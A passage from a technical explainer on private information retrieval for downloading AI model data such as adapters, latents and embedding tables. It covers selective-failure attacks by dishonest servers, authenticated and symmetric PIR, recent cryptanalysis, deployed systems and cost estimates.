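Adding servers can't solve this. Henzinger and Ragavan show that with their approach, the number of entries per server can't fall below about √n. For the latents, that is 362 entries, or 11 MB from each server, again ignoring constants. They note that fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any computation on encrypted data, could keep communication small, with little growth as the database grows. The server would then do much more work per entry, and privacy would depend on a computational assumption. They give no measurements for this version.

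When the catalogue changes, clients of these schemes have nothing to update because they store nothing. The servers must rebuild their tables, since every entry depends on every record. Changing the 12 in the example to 13 would alter all eight entries. The time to rebuild a table grows only slightly faster than the database's length, so operators could collect changes and rebuild once a day. As in the XOR scheme, both servers would have to switch to the new version together.

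## What stays visible, and what a dishonest server can do

PIR hides which record a client retrieves, but the server can still observe the client's network address, the time and number of its queries, which catalogue they go to, and how many bytes the server sends back.

These details can be enough to identify a record. If only one album in a gallery of latents has 37 pictures, a client that sends 37 queries within a few seconds has probably opened that album. A query that arrives just after the operator announces a new adapter is probably for that adapter. A client can hide such patterns by querying on a fixed schedule and filling unused slots with dummy queries for random records. The server can't tell a dummy from a real query, so it does the full work for both.

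The client also needs to find a record's position privately, because searching for "oncology" on the provider's website would reveal as much as downloading the record openly. For adapters, the client can download a list of all 10,000 names and descriptions, which is only 1 MB at 100 bytes per entry, and search it locally.

### Padding adapters of different sizes

PIR schemes assume records of equal length, but adapters vary in size. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 adapters take 20 MB each and the other 1,000 take 200 MB. The operator could put the two sizes in separate PIR databases, but a query to the second would show the server that the client wants one of those 1,000 adapters. If only one adapter were that large, the query would identify it.

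To hide the size completely, the operator has to pad every adapter to 200 MB. A client fetching a 20 MB adapter then has to download 200 MB, which takes 16 seconds instead of 1.6 at 100 megabits per second. With the two-server XOR scheme, it downloads 400 MB, 20 times the adapter's size.

Padding adds much less work for the server. If the padding is all zeros, it adds nothing to any sum, and the server can locate it without the query. A server using the XOR scheme can skip it and process the 380 GB of real data instead of 2 TB.

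Cutting the adapters into 20 MB pieces doesn't avoid the extra download. A small adapter has one piece and a large one has ten, so the number of pieces a client fetches reveals the adapter's size unless every client fetches ten. A client that needs only one piece must therefore stay connected until it has fetched all ten. Alternatively, a client could fetch one piece every hour, whether or not it wants anything. A small adapter would then take one fetch and a large one would take ten, spread over ten hours, and the client would fetch 480 MB of pieces a day.

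### Later requests can reveal the choice

What a client does after the download can undo the protection. An adapter works only with the base model its developer trained it on. If a client fetches an adapter privately and then openly downloads a base model that only 40 of the 10,000 adapters fit, the server can narrow the choice to those 40. Openly checking for a newer version of the adapter, or sending a crash report that includes its name, would reveal exactly which one the client chose.

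The client therefore has to fetch related files privately too, or already have them. Downloading a base model privately means querying something like the checkpoint catalogue, which takes far more communication and server computation than fetching an adapter. A device with its base model preinstalled avoids this download.

### Corrupting one record and watching the client

A server that breaks the protocol can learn more than the leaks described so far, which are available even to a server that follows it. In the four-record example, a server that suspects the client wants the second record can replace the 12 with random data and answer the query as usual. If the client wanted another record, it gets the correct data and notices nothing. If it wanted the second, it gets a damaged file and may complain, try again or download the file openly from somewhere else, and any of these reactions confirms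 the server's guess.

Kushilevitz and Ostrovsky described this selective-failure attack in their 1997 paper. *Publicly Verifiable Private Information Retrieval Protocols Based on Function Secret Sharing* (2025) points out that the attack exploits the way software handles errors. It doesn't break the encryption, so a scheme with a sound privacy proof can still leak.

A client that retries automatically reveals more. Suppose the server divides the adapters into ten groups of 1,000. On each attempt it leaves a different group intact and corrupts the other nine. The client stops retrying when its own group is intact, so the server learns from the number of attempts which group contains the client's adapter.

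A digital signature on each adapter lets the client detect a false file and refuse to load it, but doesn't keep the client's choice private. The check fails only if the client wanted a record that the server corrupted, so its result reveals the choice. A published list of hashes (short fingerprints of the files), which takes 32 bytes per adapter and 320 KB in total, has the same weakness.

Signatures that cover only the file's contents can also fail to protect it. Colombo, Nikitin and colleagues (2023) note in *Authenticated private information retrieval* that a server could then swap two records or return an old version, and the signature would still be valid. Each signature must therefore also cover the record's position and the version of the catalogue.

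A client could avoid the leak by behaving the same way after a success and a failure, but this is hard when the user is waiting for the adapter. Authenticated PIR, as Colombo and colleagues define it, must keep the index private even if the servers learn whether the client accepted the answer. The client therefore has to reject a false answer whichever record it wanted, so that the servers learn nothing about the index from a rejection.

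### Checking the answers of two servers

The XOR scheme already has most of what this requires. In the earlier example, server B received the set {1, 2, 4} and returned 0010. If it returns 0011 instead, the client recovers 1101 instead of 1100. The last bit would flip whichever record the client wanted. Even if server B damages only record 4 in its own copy, it can work out how its answer will change from the query it received, which is independent of the index.

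The client therefore needs a check that fails after any such change. Colombo and colleagues use a Merkle tree. The servers hash every record together with its position, then hash the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. They attach to each record a proof containing the hashes needed to recompute the root from that record.

1. The client fetches a record and its proof with the XOR scheme, and each server also sends the root.
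2. If the roots differ, the client rejects the answer. If at least one server is honest, matching roots are correct.
3. The client recomputes the root from the record and the proof. Any change to either one gives a different root.

Some signature schemes would not work here, because changing a few bits can turn one valid signature into another. A server could then choose a change that leaves only one record's signature valid.

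Colombo and colleagues found that, for 1 KB records, authentication multiplied running time by at most 2.9 and communication by at most 1.8. The overhead is smaller for longer records. In their directory of 3.5 million encryption keys, a lookup took 1.11 seconds with authentication and 1.10 without. A proof for one latent contains 17 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 544 bytes in total, which adds less than 2% to a 32 KB record.

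Schemes whose privacy doesn't depend on limits on the servers' computing power can have the same protection. Ke, Qin and Zhang (2026) prove in *Information-Theoretic Authenticated PIR* that some multi-server schemes designed only to detect wrong answers already resist selective failure, with no overhead. The scheme must detect false answers from at least as many colluding servers as its privacy can withstand, with a negligible chance of error.

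All these clients can detect a false answer but can't correct it, so a dishonest server can still deny service. Colombo and colleagues list schemes that recover the correct record despite malicious servers, but these schemes need more than half of the servers to be honest.

### Checking the answers of one server

With a single server, the client has no second copy of the database to compare against, so it needs a digest from a source it trusts, such as the publisher of the adapters or a public log. The digest is a short value that commits the server to one version of the database. Colombo and colleagues built a single-server scheme of this kind from LWE, but it retrieves one bit at a time and is 30 to 100 times slower than SimplePIR.

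*VeriSimplePIR* (de Castro and Lee, 2024) brought the overhead much closer to SimplePIR's, and Zhang and colleagues removed most of the remaining difference in 2026. In both schemes, the client prepares a secret test before its first query. It picks a random 0 or 1 for each row of the database, then uses encryption to obtain the sum of the rows marked 1 without revealing which rows they are.

In the SimplePIR example, the rows were (7, 12) and (5, 9). If the client marks both, it learns their sum, (12, 21). Its encrypted query was (682, 169), and the server's answers were 802 and 931. Keeping the last three digits as before, the client compares two numbers:

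- The row sum multiplied by the query: 12 × 682 + 21 × 169 = 11,733, which becomes 733.
- The sum of the server's answers for the marked rows: 802 + 931 = 1,733, which also becomes 733.

If the server changes the 12 to 13, its first answer becomes 971 and the second total becomes 902 instead of 733, so the client rejects the answer. The client would almost certainly also reject the answer if it wanted a record in the other column, because the server would still multiply the altered record by a random-looking number.

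A single list does not catch errors in rows marked 0, so the client prepares many lists. With 40 lists, the chance of missing an error is at most 2^−40. The server also has to prove that the row sums come from the database it committed to, and that no entry is large enough to make the noise exceed its limit.

On an 8 GB database of one-byte records, Zhang and colleagues' scheme exchanges 836 KB per query, the same as SimplePIR, and takes about 2% longer. VeriSimplePIR exchanges 1,024 KB and takes 57% longer than SimplePIR. But a client using Zhang and colleagues' scheme must download 3.0 to 3.5 GB before its first query, depending on the version, which is around 40% of the database.

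*Verifiable PIR with Small Client Storage* (Rathee, Lee and Popa, 2025) reduces client storage for an 8 GB database from over 1 GB with VeriSimplePIR to 512 KB, but its server throughput is 2.5 times lower. According to the abstract of a talk on the paper, a query takes 1.1 to 1.4 times as long in total as with HintlessPIR, which doesn't verify the server's answers.

In VeriSimplePIR, even a dishonest server's digest commits it to some database, but not necessarily the right one. A server could give one client the digest of a catalogue in which adapter 4 is damaged. Every answer would pass the test, and the client would discover the damage only if it fetched adapter 4. This is selective failure again, so clients still need a trusted digest, and a new one whenever the catalogue changes.

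### Clients that take more than one record

A dishonest client can also get more than one record from a query. In the two-server example, it could send {1} to server A and {2} to server B and receive both 7 and 12. In some schemes, even an honest client gets more than it asked for. SimplePIR, for example, returns a whole column. The extra data doesn't matter for openly licensed files, but it does if the provider sells adapters individually or releases a checkpoint only to approved researchers.

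Symmetric PIR also requires that each query give the client at most one record and no information about the others. It combines PIR with oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver gets one of several items from a sender without the sender learning which.

Applying this protection to every byte of a large catalogue would add a lot of overhead, but the provider can encrypt each adapter under its own key, as Popcorn does with films, and protect only the keys. A client that downloads extra adapters then can't decrypt them without their keys. At 16 bytes each, the keys for 10,000 adapters form a table of only 160 KB.

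A 1999 method by Naor and Pinkas can release one key from this table. With four adapters, numbered 00, 01, 10 and 11, it works as follows.

1. The server makes two pairs of temporary keys, a₀ and a₁, and b₀ and b₁. It encrypts each entry in the table under one key from each pair, according to the adapter's number. Entry 01, for example, needs a₀ and b₁.
2. The client uses oblivious transfer to get one key from each pair. To open entry 01, it takes a₀ and b₁.
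3. The client downloads the whole encrypted table and opens the one entry for which it has both keys.

For 10,000 adapters, the server needs 14 pairs. It must make new pairs for every sale, because a client with a₀ and b₁ from one sale and a₁ and b₀ from another could open all four entries. The server must therefore encrypt the 160 KB table again for each sale, but not the adapters.

This protects the provider but leaves the buyer open to selective failure. The provider can corrupt one key in the table, and a customer who paid for that adapter will very likely complain, which reveals which adapter they bought.

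### What the provider can no longer count or charge for

A provider normally knows how often clients download each adapter. It uses these counts to pay developers, rank search results and decide what to remove. With PIR it knows only the total number of queries. It can't charge different prices for adapters in the same database or limit one of them to certain users unless it adds further protocols.

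Two non-colluding servers can recover the counts without learning any one client's choice. Suppose a client has fetched the second of four records and wants to report (0, 1, 0, 0). It splits this into two random-looking lists, such as (37, 82, 5, 61) and (63, 19, 95, 39), and sends one to each server. The two lists add up to the original when only the last two digits of each sum are kept. Each server adds up the lists it receives from all clients and publishes its totals. Adding the two servers' totals gives the number of times each record was downloaded. The distributed point functions described earlier can shorten these lists, just as they shorten queries.

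A client could inflate the counts by reporting 50 downloads instead of one, unless the protocol makes it prove that its report is valid. When few clients report, the servers should wait for more reports or add random noise, because if only one client reports on a given day, the total reveals its choice.

The simplest way to charge is a subscription or the same price for every adapter. The server can also keep a separate database for each price or access level, but each query then reveals which level the client used. In 2001, Aiello, Ishai and Reingold proposed a more private method called priced oblivious transfer. A buyer pays a deposit, and each purchase reduces the balance by the item's price without the seller learning the item or the price. To enforce access rules, Camenisch, Dubovitskaya and Neven proposed a protocol in 2009 that lets users prove they hold the credentials for the record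 they are fetching, without revealing the record or the credentials.

### A broken scheme based on codes

With one server, all of this privacy depends on a mathematical problem staying hard for as long as the server might keep the queries.

In *Cryptanalysis of a PIR Scheme based on Linear Codes over Rings*, Kurmann, Lage and Weger (2026) broke a scheme that used error-correcting codes instead of the lattices behind LWE. The client's query is a table of numbers with a block of rows for each file. The block for the wanted file contains an extra component, which the design was supposed to hide among random-looking numbers.

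In the attack, the server removes one block at a time and measures how many independent rows remain. That number falls when the server removes the block for the wanted file, so it can quickly find the file's index with high probability. The scheme modified an earlier one that other researchers had broken with a similar test. According to Kurmann and colleagues, no secure and efficient PIR scheme based on codes is known.

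### New attacks on lattice problems

Lattice problems have withstood attacks for much longer, but in November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems, including some versions of ring LWE. The algorithm targets the kind of polynomials that ring-based PIR schemes use, whereas SimplePIR and FrodoPIR use plain LWE.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from CIRG, a group of cryptographers that reviews such discoveries, says the attack is far from practical. It would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the US government's lattice-based encryption and signature standards. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream unstructured lattice systems, and no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on structured or unstructured ones.

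For a fixed number of polynomials, CIRG gives the attack's running time as d^(O(log d)), where d is the number of coefficients in each polynomial. If the running time is written as a power of two, raising d from 256 to 2,048 roughly doubles the exponent, whereas exponential growth in d would increase it eightfold. Large rings may therefore add less protection against quantum computers than designers assumed.

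CIRG's estimate doesn't apply directly to PIR. The standards use values of d between 256 and 1,024 (Ryan 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*), while PIR schemes often use 2,048 or 4,096. PIR schemes also choose a different modulus and error size, both of which Ryan notes strongly affect whether an attack succeeds. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten practical systems. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

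On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement that these weaknesses are unrelated to Anthropic's lattice papers and don't affect the US post-quantum standards. The main US standards rest on structured lattices, so this is mildly reassuring for PIR based on LWE, but the companies didn't mention PIR or say that lattice problems in general are safe.

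The statement doesn't identify the affected algorithms, so it's unclear whether PIR schemes based on factoring, such as ZipPIR, are at risk. If the weaknesses affect transport encryption, an eavesdropper could read the messages between client and server, but would still have to break the PIR scheme to learn which record the client wanted. The two-server XOR scheme's privacy against a single server doesn't depend on any of these problems, but an eavesdropper who decrypted the client's connections to both servers could compare the two sets and find the index.

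## Systems that fetch embeddings and other model data privately

PIR can deliver only an item that is already in the database and whose position the client knows. It can therefore deliver the stored latent of a picture the provider generated earlier, but not a latent that a model must compute from a user's new prompt. Hiding that prompt requires private inference, in which the server runs the model on encrypted data. Embedding tables suit PIR well because the provider fixes the table when it trains the model, and the number of a word or product can serve as the position of its row.

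### Finding the position

Downloading a list of names is practical for the adapters, but a list of two billion products at ten bytes each would take 20 GB. Keyword PIR avoids this download by letting the client look up a record by name. Distributed point functions support this with two servers, as described earlier.

In *Call Me By My Name*, Celi and Davidson convert single-server schemes based on LWE into keyword schemes. The server stores the records in a filter, a table in which each record is the sum of several cells. Public hash functions map a record's name to the positions of its cells. With the four example records, the cells might hold 3, 4, 2, 8 and 1.

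| Name | Cells | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| B | 2 and 4 | 4 + 8 = 12 |
| C | 1 and 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| D | 4 and 5 | 8 + 1 = 9 |

A client that wants B hashes the name to get positions 2 and 4, then encrypts the list 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. The server multiplies and adds as usual and returns an encryption of 4 + 8 = 12. A name that isn't in the catalogue also produces a sum, so the server stores a short fingerprint of the name with each record for the client to check.

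### Embedding tables too large for a phone

Lam and colleagues, from Meta and several universities, ran the main experiment on fetching model data with PIR. They wanted phones to run recommendation models on data that never leaves the phone, such as the products a user has clicked on. The model looks up one embedding per product, so the embeddings it requests reveal the user's history.

The neural network takes up only a few megabytes, but the tables are much larger. In one real recommendation model, the five most important features that are available only on the device used tables of 3 to 20 million rows. At 144 bytes per row, these tables took up 9.5 GB, while the average phone app is 34 MB. Each recommendation needed about 105 lookups, but only 2.44% were new from one recommendation to the next, so a phone that kept its old rows would need two or three new ones each time.

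Lam and colleagues put copies of the tables on two non-colluding servers with GPUs. For each lookup, the phone sends each server a distributed point function key.

### Expanding the keys on a GPU

For the latents, the servers spend most of their time reading records. For embeddings, expanding the key can take longer than reading the table because the records are so short. In this design, every leaf of the key's tree is a 128-bit number instead of a single bit, so a table with a million rows needs at least a million AES operations per key.

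A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and there are two obvious ways to divide the tree among them.

- *One thread per leaf*: Each thread works down from the root to its own leaf. The threads repeat much of each other's work, so a tree with a million leaves and 20 levels takes about 20 million operations.
- *One level at a time*: The threads compute a whole level, store it and move on to the next. They repeat nothing, but for a batch of 512 queries the last level alone takes up 8 GB.

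Lam and colleagues instead process 128 nodes at a time and follow them down to the leaves before starting on the next group. The GPU then keeps only 128 nodes per level for each query, or about 21 MB for the same batch. It also multiplies each leaf by its table row immediately and adds the result to a running total, so it never stores the full list of leaves. Combining these two steps made the program more than 1.5 times as fast.

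An Nvidia V100 GPU answered 1,358 queries per second on a table of a million 256-byte rows, compared with 21 for an optimised CPU program using 32 threads. GPUs lack the built-in AES circuits that CPUs have. Replacing AES with the ChaCha20 cipher raised throughput from 965 to 3,640 queries per second in a test with batches of 512.

### Lookups the model can do without

Making 105 lookups with separate queries would take 105 passes over the tables. Lam and colleagues reduce this work by designing the lookups and the model together.

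- *Bins*: The servers divide each table into bins, and the phone sends one query to each bin. All these queries together take only one pass over the table. If two wanted rows are in the same bin, the phone gets only one of them.
- *A hot table*: A few popular rows account for most lookups, so the servers keep copies of them in a small extra table, which is cheaper to query. The phone always sends the same number of queries to each table. It adds dummy queries if it has too few lookups and drops some if it has too many.
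- *Co-location*: Each row also holds the embeddings that the model most often uses with it, so one query can deliver several. One to three extra embeddings worked best for recommendations, and four or five for language.

Dropping a lookup would be unacceptable for a file, but a recommendation model only loses one of its many inputs.

The tests covered film recommendations (MovieLens), advertisements on the shopping site Taobao, and a small language model (WikiText2). Each inference (one run of the model) could take at most 300 milliseconds and use at most 300 KB of communication. The table shows how many inferences per second the system supported. The last column allows for a drop in quality of up to 0.5% for the recommendation models and 5% for the language model.

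| Task | Rows in table | Processor baseline | GPU, quality maintained | GPU, slightly lower quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 131,000 | 5 | 577 | 2,306 |
| MovieLens | 27,000 | 44 | 2,821 | 5,476 |
| Taobao | 900,000 | 8,000 | 64,000 | 256,000 |

With quality maintained, the speedup averaged 39-fold and ranged from 8-fold for Taobao to 115-fold for WikiText2. The GPU program contributed a factor of 10 to 20, and the joint design contributed up to another factor of 2 to 5, though it brought no gain for MovieLens within these limits. Taobao's rates are high because each inference needs fewer than three lookups on average, compared with 72 for MovieLens.

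Two of the tests are weak evidence of whether PIR is worthwhile. The MovieLens table is only 3 MB, so a phone could download all of it with the same communication as ten inferences at the 300 KB limit. The Taobao model scores 0.58 on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5, so it has little quality to lose. PIR is much easier to justify for the real model, which has 9.5 GB of tables, but the speeds listed in the table come from the smaller public datasets.

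Lam and colleagues estimate that an inference takes less than 500 milliseconds, including network time and computation on the phone. The estimate assumes a 60 megabit-per-second connection and uses a Core i3 processor in place of the phone's. They also argue that selective-failure attacks would be difficult, because a corrupted embedding makes a recommendation only slightly worse and causes no error visible to the servers.

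### Faster lookups since 2024

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) reports 5.2 times the speed of Lam and colleagues' program on a table of 16.8 million rows. The design also rejects false answers. But the requested row is visible inside its protected hardware modules, so users have to trust the hardware not to leak it. Some of the performance figures also come from simulation. Without the modules, adding checks like those of Colombo and colleagues cut the throughput of Lam and colleagues' program to 45% of its original level.

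The slowest step depends on the hardware and the length of the records. *IM-PIR* (2025) found that the main bottleneck was the XOR scan of the database rather than key expansion, and moved that scan into memory chips that can compute.

Single-server systems on GPUs, such as those of Ji and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, do not need a second operator. However, two-server systems exchange less data when records are short. One lookup in a table of 20 million rows would exchange about 520 KB with SandwichPIR's message format and embeddings grouped into 32 KB records, compared with about 3.5 KB with distributed point functions.

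If the model runs on the server, the client doesn't need to receive the embedding. *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) performs the lookup on encrypted data and leaves the result encrypted for the rest of the model to use. It first compresses the embedding table, and stronger compression lowers the model's accuracy.

### Fetching many records at once

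A client that opens an album of latents needs every picture, so it can't drop any lookups. Batch PIR fetches a list of records with much less server work than separate queries. For 100 latents, separate queries would take 100 passes over the catalogue, or 400 GB of scanning. *Batch PIR and Labeled PSI with Oblivious Ciphertext Compression* (Bienstock, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Angel and colleagues that avoids most of this scanning.

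1. The server sets up 150 buckets, 1.5 for each record the client wants. Using three public hash functions, it puts a copy of every latent into three buckets. Together the buckets hold 12 GB, an average of 82 MB each.
2. The client assigns each wanted latent to one of its three buckets, with no more than one per bucket. If a bucket is taken, the client moves the latent already there to another of its own buckets. This procedure, called cuckoo hashing, almost always finds a place for every latent.
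3. The client sends an ordinary PIR query to every bucket. In this case, 100 queries are real and 50 are dummies.

The server processes 12 GB instead of 400 GB, about 33 times less. This method saves arithmetic as well as memory reads, while cross-client batching saves only memory reads. Since every bucket receives a query, the server can't tell which buckets the client needs. It still learns the batch size, so clients should pad their lists to a standard length.

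In the original method, the client also needs a map of the whole catalogue to find each latent's position within its bucket. Keyword PIR inside each bucket removes the need for this map.

The dummies increase the number of answers by half. Bienstock and colleagues remove most of this overhead by making every dummy answer an encryption of zero. Suppose there are three answers, one of them a dummy, and only the client knows which. The server returns two encrypted sums, the first answer plus the second and the second plus the third, and the client can recover both real answers from them wherever the dummy is. If the answers are 12, 0 and 9, the client decrypts 12 and 9. If they are 0, 12 and 9, it decrypts 12 and 21, then subtracts 12 from 21 to get 9.

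For larger batches, the server needs to send only about 5% more answers than the client wants, instead of 50%. The technique also works with two servers. For the 100 latents, it would reduce the download from 9.6 MB to 6.7 MB.

### Downloading part of a model to train it

In federated learning, users' devices train a shared model without uploading their data. In each round, a device downloads the model, trains it on local data and sends back the changes. *Secure Federated Submodel Learning* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the full model is far too large for a device to download and train. Taobao sells about two billion products, and a table with 18 numbers for each takes 134 GB. A user whose history contains 100 products needs only about 7 KB of it.

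Requesting those rows would reveal the products, and so would uploading changes to the rows. In tests with 100 users per round, 86.7% of the updates to a given row came from only one user. Niu and colleagues say PIR may be a good choice for the download, but it doesn't hide the upload, which is the harder problem. For both steps, each device in their system uses a set of rows with some real ones randomly left out and some false ones added. This gives users plausible deniability, which is weaker protection than PIR's, and cuts communication by about 80% compared with using the whole model.

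*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) listed as an open question whether devices could efficiently train parts of a model while keeping their choice of part private. *SecEmb* (Mai, Ding and colleagues, 2025) does this for embedding tables, using two non-colluding servers. The device downloads rows with distributed point functions, much as in Lam and colleagues' system. To upload a change, it makes keys that expand to the change at the right row and to zero everywhere else. Each server expands the keys from all devices and adds up the results. The servers then combine their totals, which reveals the overall change to each row but not which devices contributed to it.

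The keys are short, and a device uploads data only for the rows it used, not for every submodel as in Kim and Lee's scheme. Mai and colleagues report up to 90 times less communication than with an efficient secure method that sends the whole table. To hide how many rows a device uses, they pad or cut each device's list of rows to the same length. In a dataset of 27,278 films, nearly 90% of users had rated no more than 300.

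These systems fetch small rows, but a device might also need a larger part of a model. *Federated Select* (Charles, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2022) defines a general operation in which each device sends keys that identify the parts it needs. A part can be one row or a whole component, such as the section that handles one language. A model might have tens to thousands of such components, so fetching one resembles fetching an adapter. The operation doesn't itself hide the keys, and the paper notes that different implementations offer different levels of privacy and communication.

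*X-Secure T-Private Federated Submodel Learning with Elastic Dropout Resilience* (2020) studies private downloads and uploads of large model parts as one problem. It assumes that the length of each submodel is much greater than the number of submodels, which is also true of the adapters and checkpoints.

### Finding documents for a language model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to a language model's prompt. PIR alone can't find these documents, because the client doesn't know which ones would answer the question. *PILLAR* (Nguyen, Trieu et al., 2026) therefore splits the search into steps that need only lookups.

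In the faster version, the server prepares a table whose rows list the documents in which particular words appear most often. The client hashes each word of the question to a row number and fetches those rows with PIR. It then uses PIR to fetch the listed documents' embeddings and ranks the documents on the device. The number of queries doesn't depend on the question's content.

On MS MARCO, a standard search dataset, this version found documents in as little as 0.098 seconds, compared with 0.293 seconds for the fastest configuration of PACMANN, an earlier system. PACMANN searches a network of similar documents step by step, using 20 rounds of communication per question. Nguyen and colleagues use PIR schemes in which the client first receives the whole database, as in Piano. The search times apply only after that download.

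*PIR-RAG* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) avoids the initial download. The server groups similar documents into clusters and publishes an embedding for the centre of each. The client picks the nearest centre and fetches the entire cluster with one query. On 5,000 documents this took 16.84 seconds. In a separate test, the download rose from 47.6 MB to 474 MB as the database grew. For 5,000 documents, 474 MB would be 95 KB per document, more than the text of most documents, so downloading the whole collection would probably take less data.

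Some providers also need to control which documents a user can read. In *P²RAG* (2026), two servers help the user rank the documents privately, and the user then fetches the text with a scheme such as SimplePIR. The servers multiply their answers by a hidden list of the permitted results, so a user who requests any other document gets nothing useful.

### Apple's private lookups

Apple uses PIR in released products. Besides the caller lookups mentioned earlier, it describes using keyword PIR to fetch a company's logo for an email and to check whether a web address leads to adult content.

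Outside developers can connect their own caller-identification and web-filtering services to the relays and PIR system that Apple uses for its own products, according to Apple's *Verify identity and establish trust*. Apple also publishes its encryption library and an example server for caller identification, as *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption* explains.

Apple's closest feature to fetching model data lets users search their photos for landmarks. It uses private nearest-neighbour search instead of PIR.

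1. The phone finds the part of a photo that may show a landmark and turns it into an embedding of 8-bit numbers.
2. The server's index of landmarks has many sections, and the phone stores a list of their centres. It picks the closest section, encrypts the embedding and sends both to the server. The server can see which section the phone chose.
3. The server compares the encrypted embedding with every landmark in that section and returns encrypted scores, along with data such as the landmarks' names.
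4. The phone decrypts the scores and chooses the best match.

Telling the server which section to search saves work, as Chor and colleagues' proposal to query one portion of a catalogue does, but it gives up some privacy. To limit this loss, phones send fake queries along with real ones, and a relay run by another company hides their network addresses. Apple describes the remaining leak using differential privacy, with ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Roughly, a user's photo library can change the probability of any pattern the server sees by a factor of at most e^0.8, or about 2.2, plus a probability of at most one in a million. The underlying system, *Wally* (2024), is efficient only when many clients are sending queries.

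### Adapters, checkpoints and stored latents

No published system appears to use PIR to serve adapters, whole checkpoints or stored latents. Research on adapters and privacy has addressed other problems. *CryptPEFT* designs adapters for private inference, and *VeilTune* (2026) lets a company train a secret adapter on another party's private data without either side seeing what the other holds. Neither hides which adapter a user downloads from a public catalogue.

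Existing systems cover some of the same record lengths. Lam and colleagues had in mind embeddings of 64 to 1,024 bytes. SandwichPIR's benchmark uses records as long as the latents. Adapters are larger than SandwichPIR's Wikipedia articles and smaller than Popcorn's films, and a checkpoint is about six times the size of one of those films.

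## When the overhead is worth paying

The operator's cost for one private download has three parts:

cost per query = bytes sent × price per byte + server time × price of the machine + preprocessing cost ÷ queries that share it.

In all the calculations here, the operator pays $0.09 for each gigabyte it sends, as in Menon and Wu's film estimate, and nothing for data it receives, as on Amazon's cloud. A GPU costs $1.80 an hour, which Sabhnani and Wu's Wikipedia estimate implies. The price of a processor core, 5 cents an hour, is an assumption and may be high, since the film estimate implies about 2 cents.

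### A million latents

Sabhnani and Wu's measurements of SandwichPIR apply directly to the latent catalogue.

- *Bandwidth*: Each reply is 112 KB, so a million replies total 114.7 GB and cost $10.32.
- *Server time*: A batch of 128 queries takes 21.0 milliseconds, or 0.164 milliseconds per query. A million queries take 164 seconds of GPU time, which costs $0.08.
- *Preprocessing*: Li and colleagues needed 2,116 seconds on one core to prepare SimplePIR's hint for 8.59 GB of 32 KB records. If SandwichPIR needs about as much work, half that amount of data would take 1,060 seconds and cost 1.5 cents for each version of the catalogue.

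Sending a million latents privately costs $10.42 in total. Sending them openly costs $2.95, so the private version is 3.5 times as expensive, which matches SandwichPIR's expansion factor. The amounts are small in absolute terms, since a user who privately fetches 100 latents a day costs the operator 38 cents a year.

At Popcorn's bandwidth price of $0.006 per GB, the total falls to 79 cents per million, about four times the cost of open delivery. If the provider also had to pay $0.09 per GB for incoming data, the queries would add another $53.

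Schemes with a hint use extra bandwidth for every client. Mahdavi and colleagues put the hints of schemes such as SimplePIR at 10 to 100 times the communication of a single query. Sending SimplePIR's 128 MB hint for the latents would cost the operator as much as sending about 1,170 SandwichPIR replies.

### What idle machines add

The $0.08 for server time is based on full batches all day. An operator that rents one GPU pays $43.20 a day no matter how few queries arrive. Below about 4.2 million queries a day, or 48 per second, the GPU costs more than the bandwidth.

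With less traffic, ordinary processor cores are cheaper than a GPU. By the earlier estimate, one core takes about 1.1 seconds to answer a YPIR query on this catalogue. At 50,000 queries a day, a single core costs $24 per million queries and the replies cost another $11. Together they cost 12 times as much as open delivery, but the total is $1.76 a day. Adding cores as traffic grows remains cheaper than renting a GPU up to about 2.8 million queries a day, though each user waits a second longer.

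### Adapters and checkpoints

The results for the other two catalogues are extrapolated from the two schemes that suit long files best. In the two-server XOR scheme, the servers send two bytes for each byte the client wants and together read the equivalent of the whole catalogue, at 10 GB per second per core. In SpiralStreamPack, a single server sends 1.24 bytes for each byte the client wants and processes 1.57 GB per second per core.

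For one adapter from two servers, the steps are:

- *Bandwidth*: 2 × 100 MB = 0.2 GB, which costs 1.8 cents.
- *Server time*: 1 TB at 10 GB per second takes 100 core-seconds, which costs 0.14 cents.
- *Preprocessing*: none.

The table applies the same steps to both schemes and both catalogues. It leaves out the one-time work of converting the files for SpiralStreamPack.

| Cost of 1,000 downloads | Bandwidth | Server time | Total | Open delivery | Ratio |
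|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters, two servers | $18.00 | $1.40 | $19.40 | $9.00 | 2.2 |
| Adapters, one server | $11.20 | $8.80 | $20.00 | $9.00 | 2.2 |
| Checkpoints, two servers | $2,880 | $22 | $2,902 | $1,440 | 2.0 |
| Checkpoints, one server | $1,786 | $142 | $1,928 | $1,440 | 1.3 |

Bandwidth is the largest cost in every row. As a check, the same method gives 6.3 cents and 37 minutes of processor time for one of Popcorn's films at Popcorn's bandwidth price, close to the 6.2 cents and 36 minutes that Gupta and colleagues reported.

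Server time per gigabyte delivered depends on the number of files in the catalogue, not their length. Every 1,000 files add about 0.9 cents per gigabyte with one server and 0.14 cents with two. Because one server sends less data, it costs less for catalogues of up to about 9,000 files, beyond which two servers are cheaper.

These totals again assume that the machines stay busy. Idle machines are expensive because of the memory they need. If cloud machines come with 8 GB of memory per core, holding 1 TB takes 125 cores and costs $6.25 an hour. Two servers cost $300 a day, which is more than the bandwidth costs until clients download about 17,000 adapters a day. At 100 adapters a day, each download would cost about $3 instead of 2 cents. For the checkpoints, the two servers cost $4,800 a day, and bandwidth costs more than that above about 1,700 downloads a day. A single server would need about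 twice the two servers' combined memory, because ring-based schemes store the data in an enlarged form.

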